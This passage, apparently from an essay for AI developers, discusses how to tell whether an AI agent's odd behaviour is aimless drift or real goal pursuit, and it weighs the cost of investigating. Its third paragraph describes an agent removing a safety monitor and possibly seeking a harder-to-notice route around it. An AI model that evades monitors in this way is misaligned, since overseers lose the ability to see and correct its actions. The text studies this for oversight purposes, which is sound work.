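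*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* would treat all of these as descriptions, because it holds that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. But these descriptions lead to different predictions. If a goal comes from the prompt, a new instruction should remove it. If it comes from a character, it should disappear when the language model takes on a different character. If it persists after both changes, developers probably have to retrain the language model to remove it.

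### Two ways to be wrong

Someone who mistakes drift for intent will look for a plan that doesn't exist. If they decide that Claude longs for cosmic unity, they might expect it to resist interruption, but the copies stopped on their own when they could. The mistake can also distort judgments about a model's welfare. Anthropic included these conversations in an assessment of Claude's possible welfare, but warned that it was deeply uncertain whether such evidence meant anything. A company that treats every odd habit as scheming will restrict useful systems and divert attention from real cases.

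Mistaking pursuit for drift leads to repairs that don't last. Making a monitor harder to remove should be enough if an agent removed it out of habit. But if the monitor was blocking something the agent was pursuing, the agent may look for another way around it, which may be harder to notice. Developers who dismiss harmless-looking incidents as quirks also have less evidence when they need to recognise a pattern.

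Whether it is worse to mistake drift for pursuit or pursuit for drift depends on how the developers would respond. Suppose that investigating a case of drift wastes one day of work, and that overlooking a case of pursuit does as much harm as losing 50 days. If p is the probability of pursuit, an investigation is worthwhile when 50p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 2 percent. If the developers would instead withdraw an agent that many people rely on, and a false alarm would do as much harm as losing ten days, the threshold rises to about 17 percent. Rerunning a task with the monitor in the reference version would take far less time than either response.
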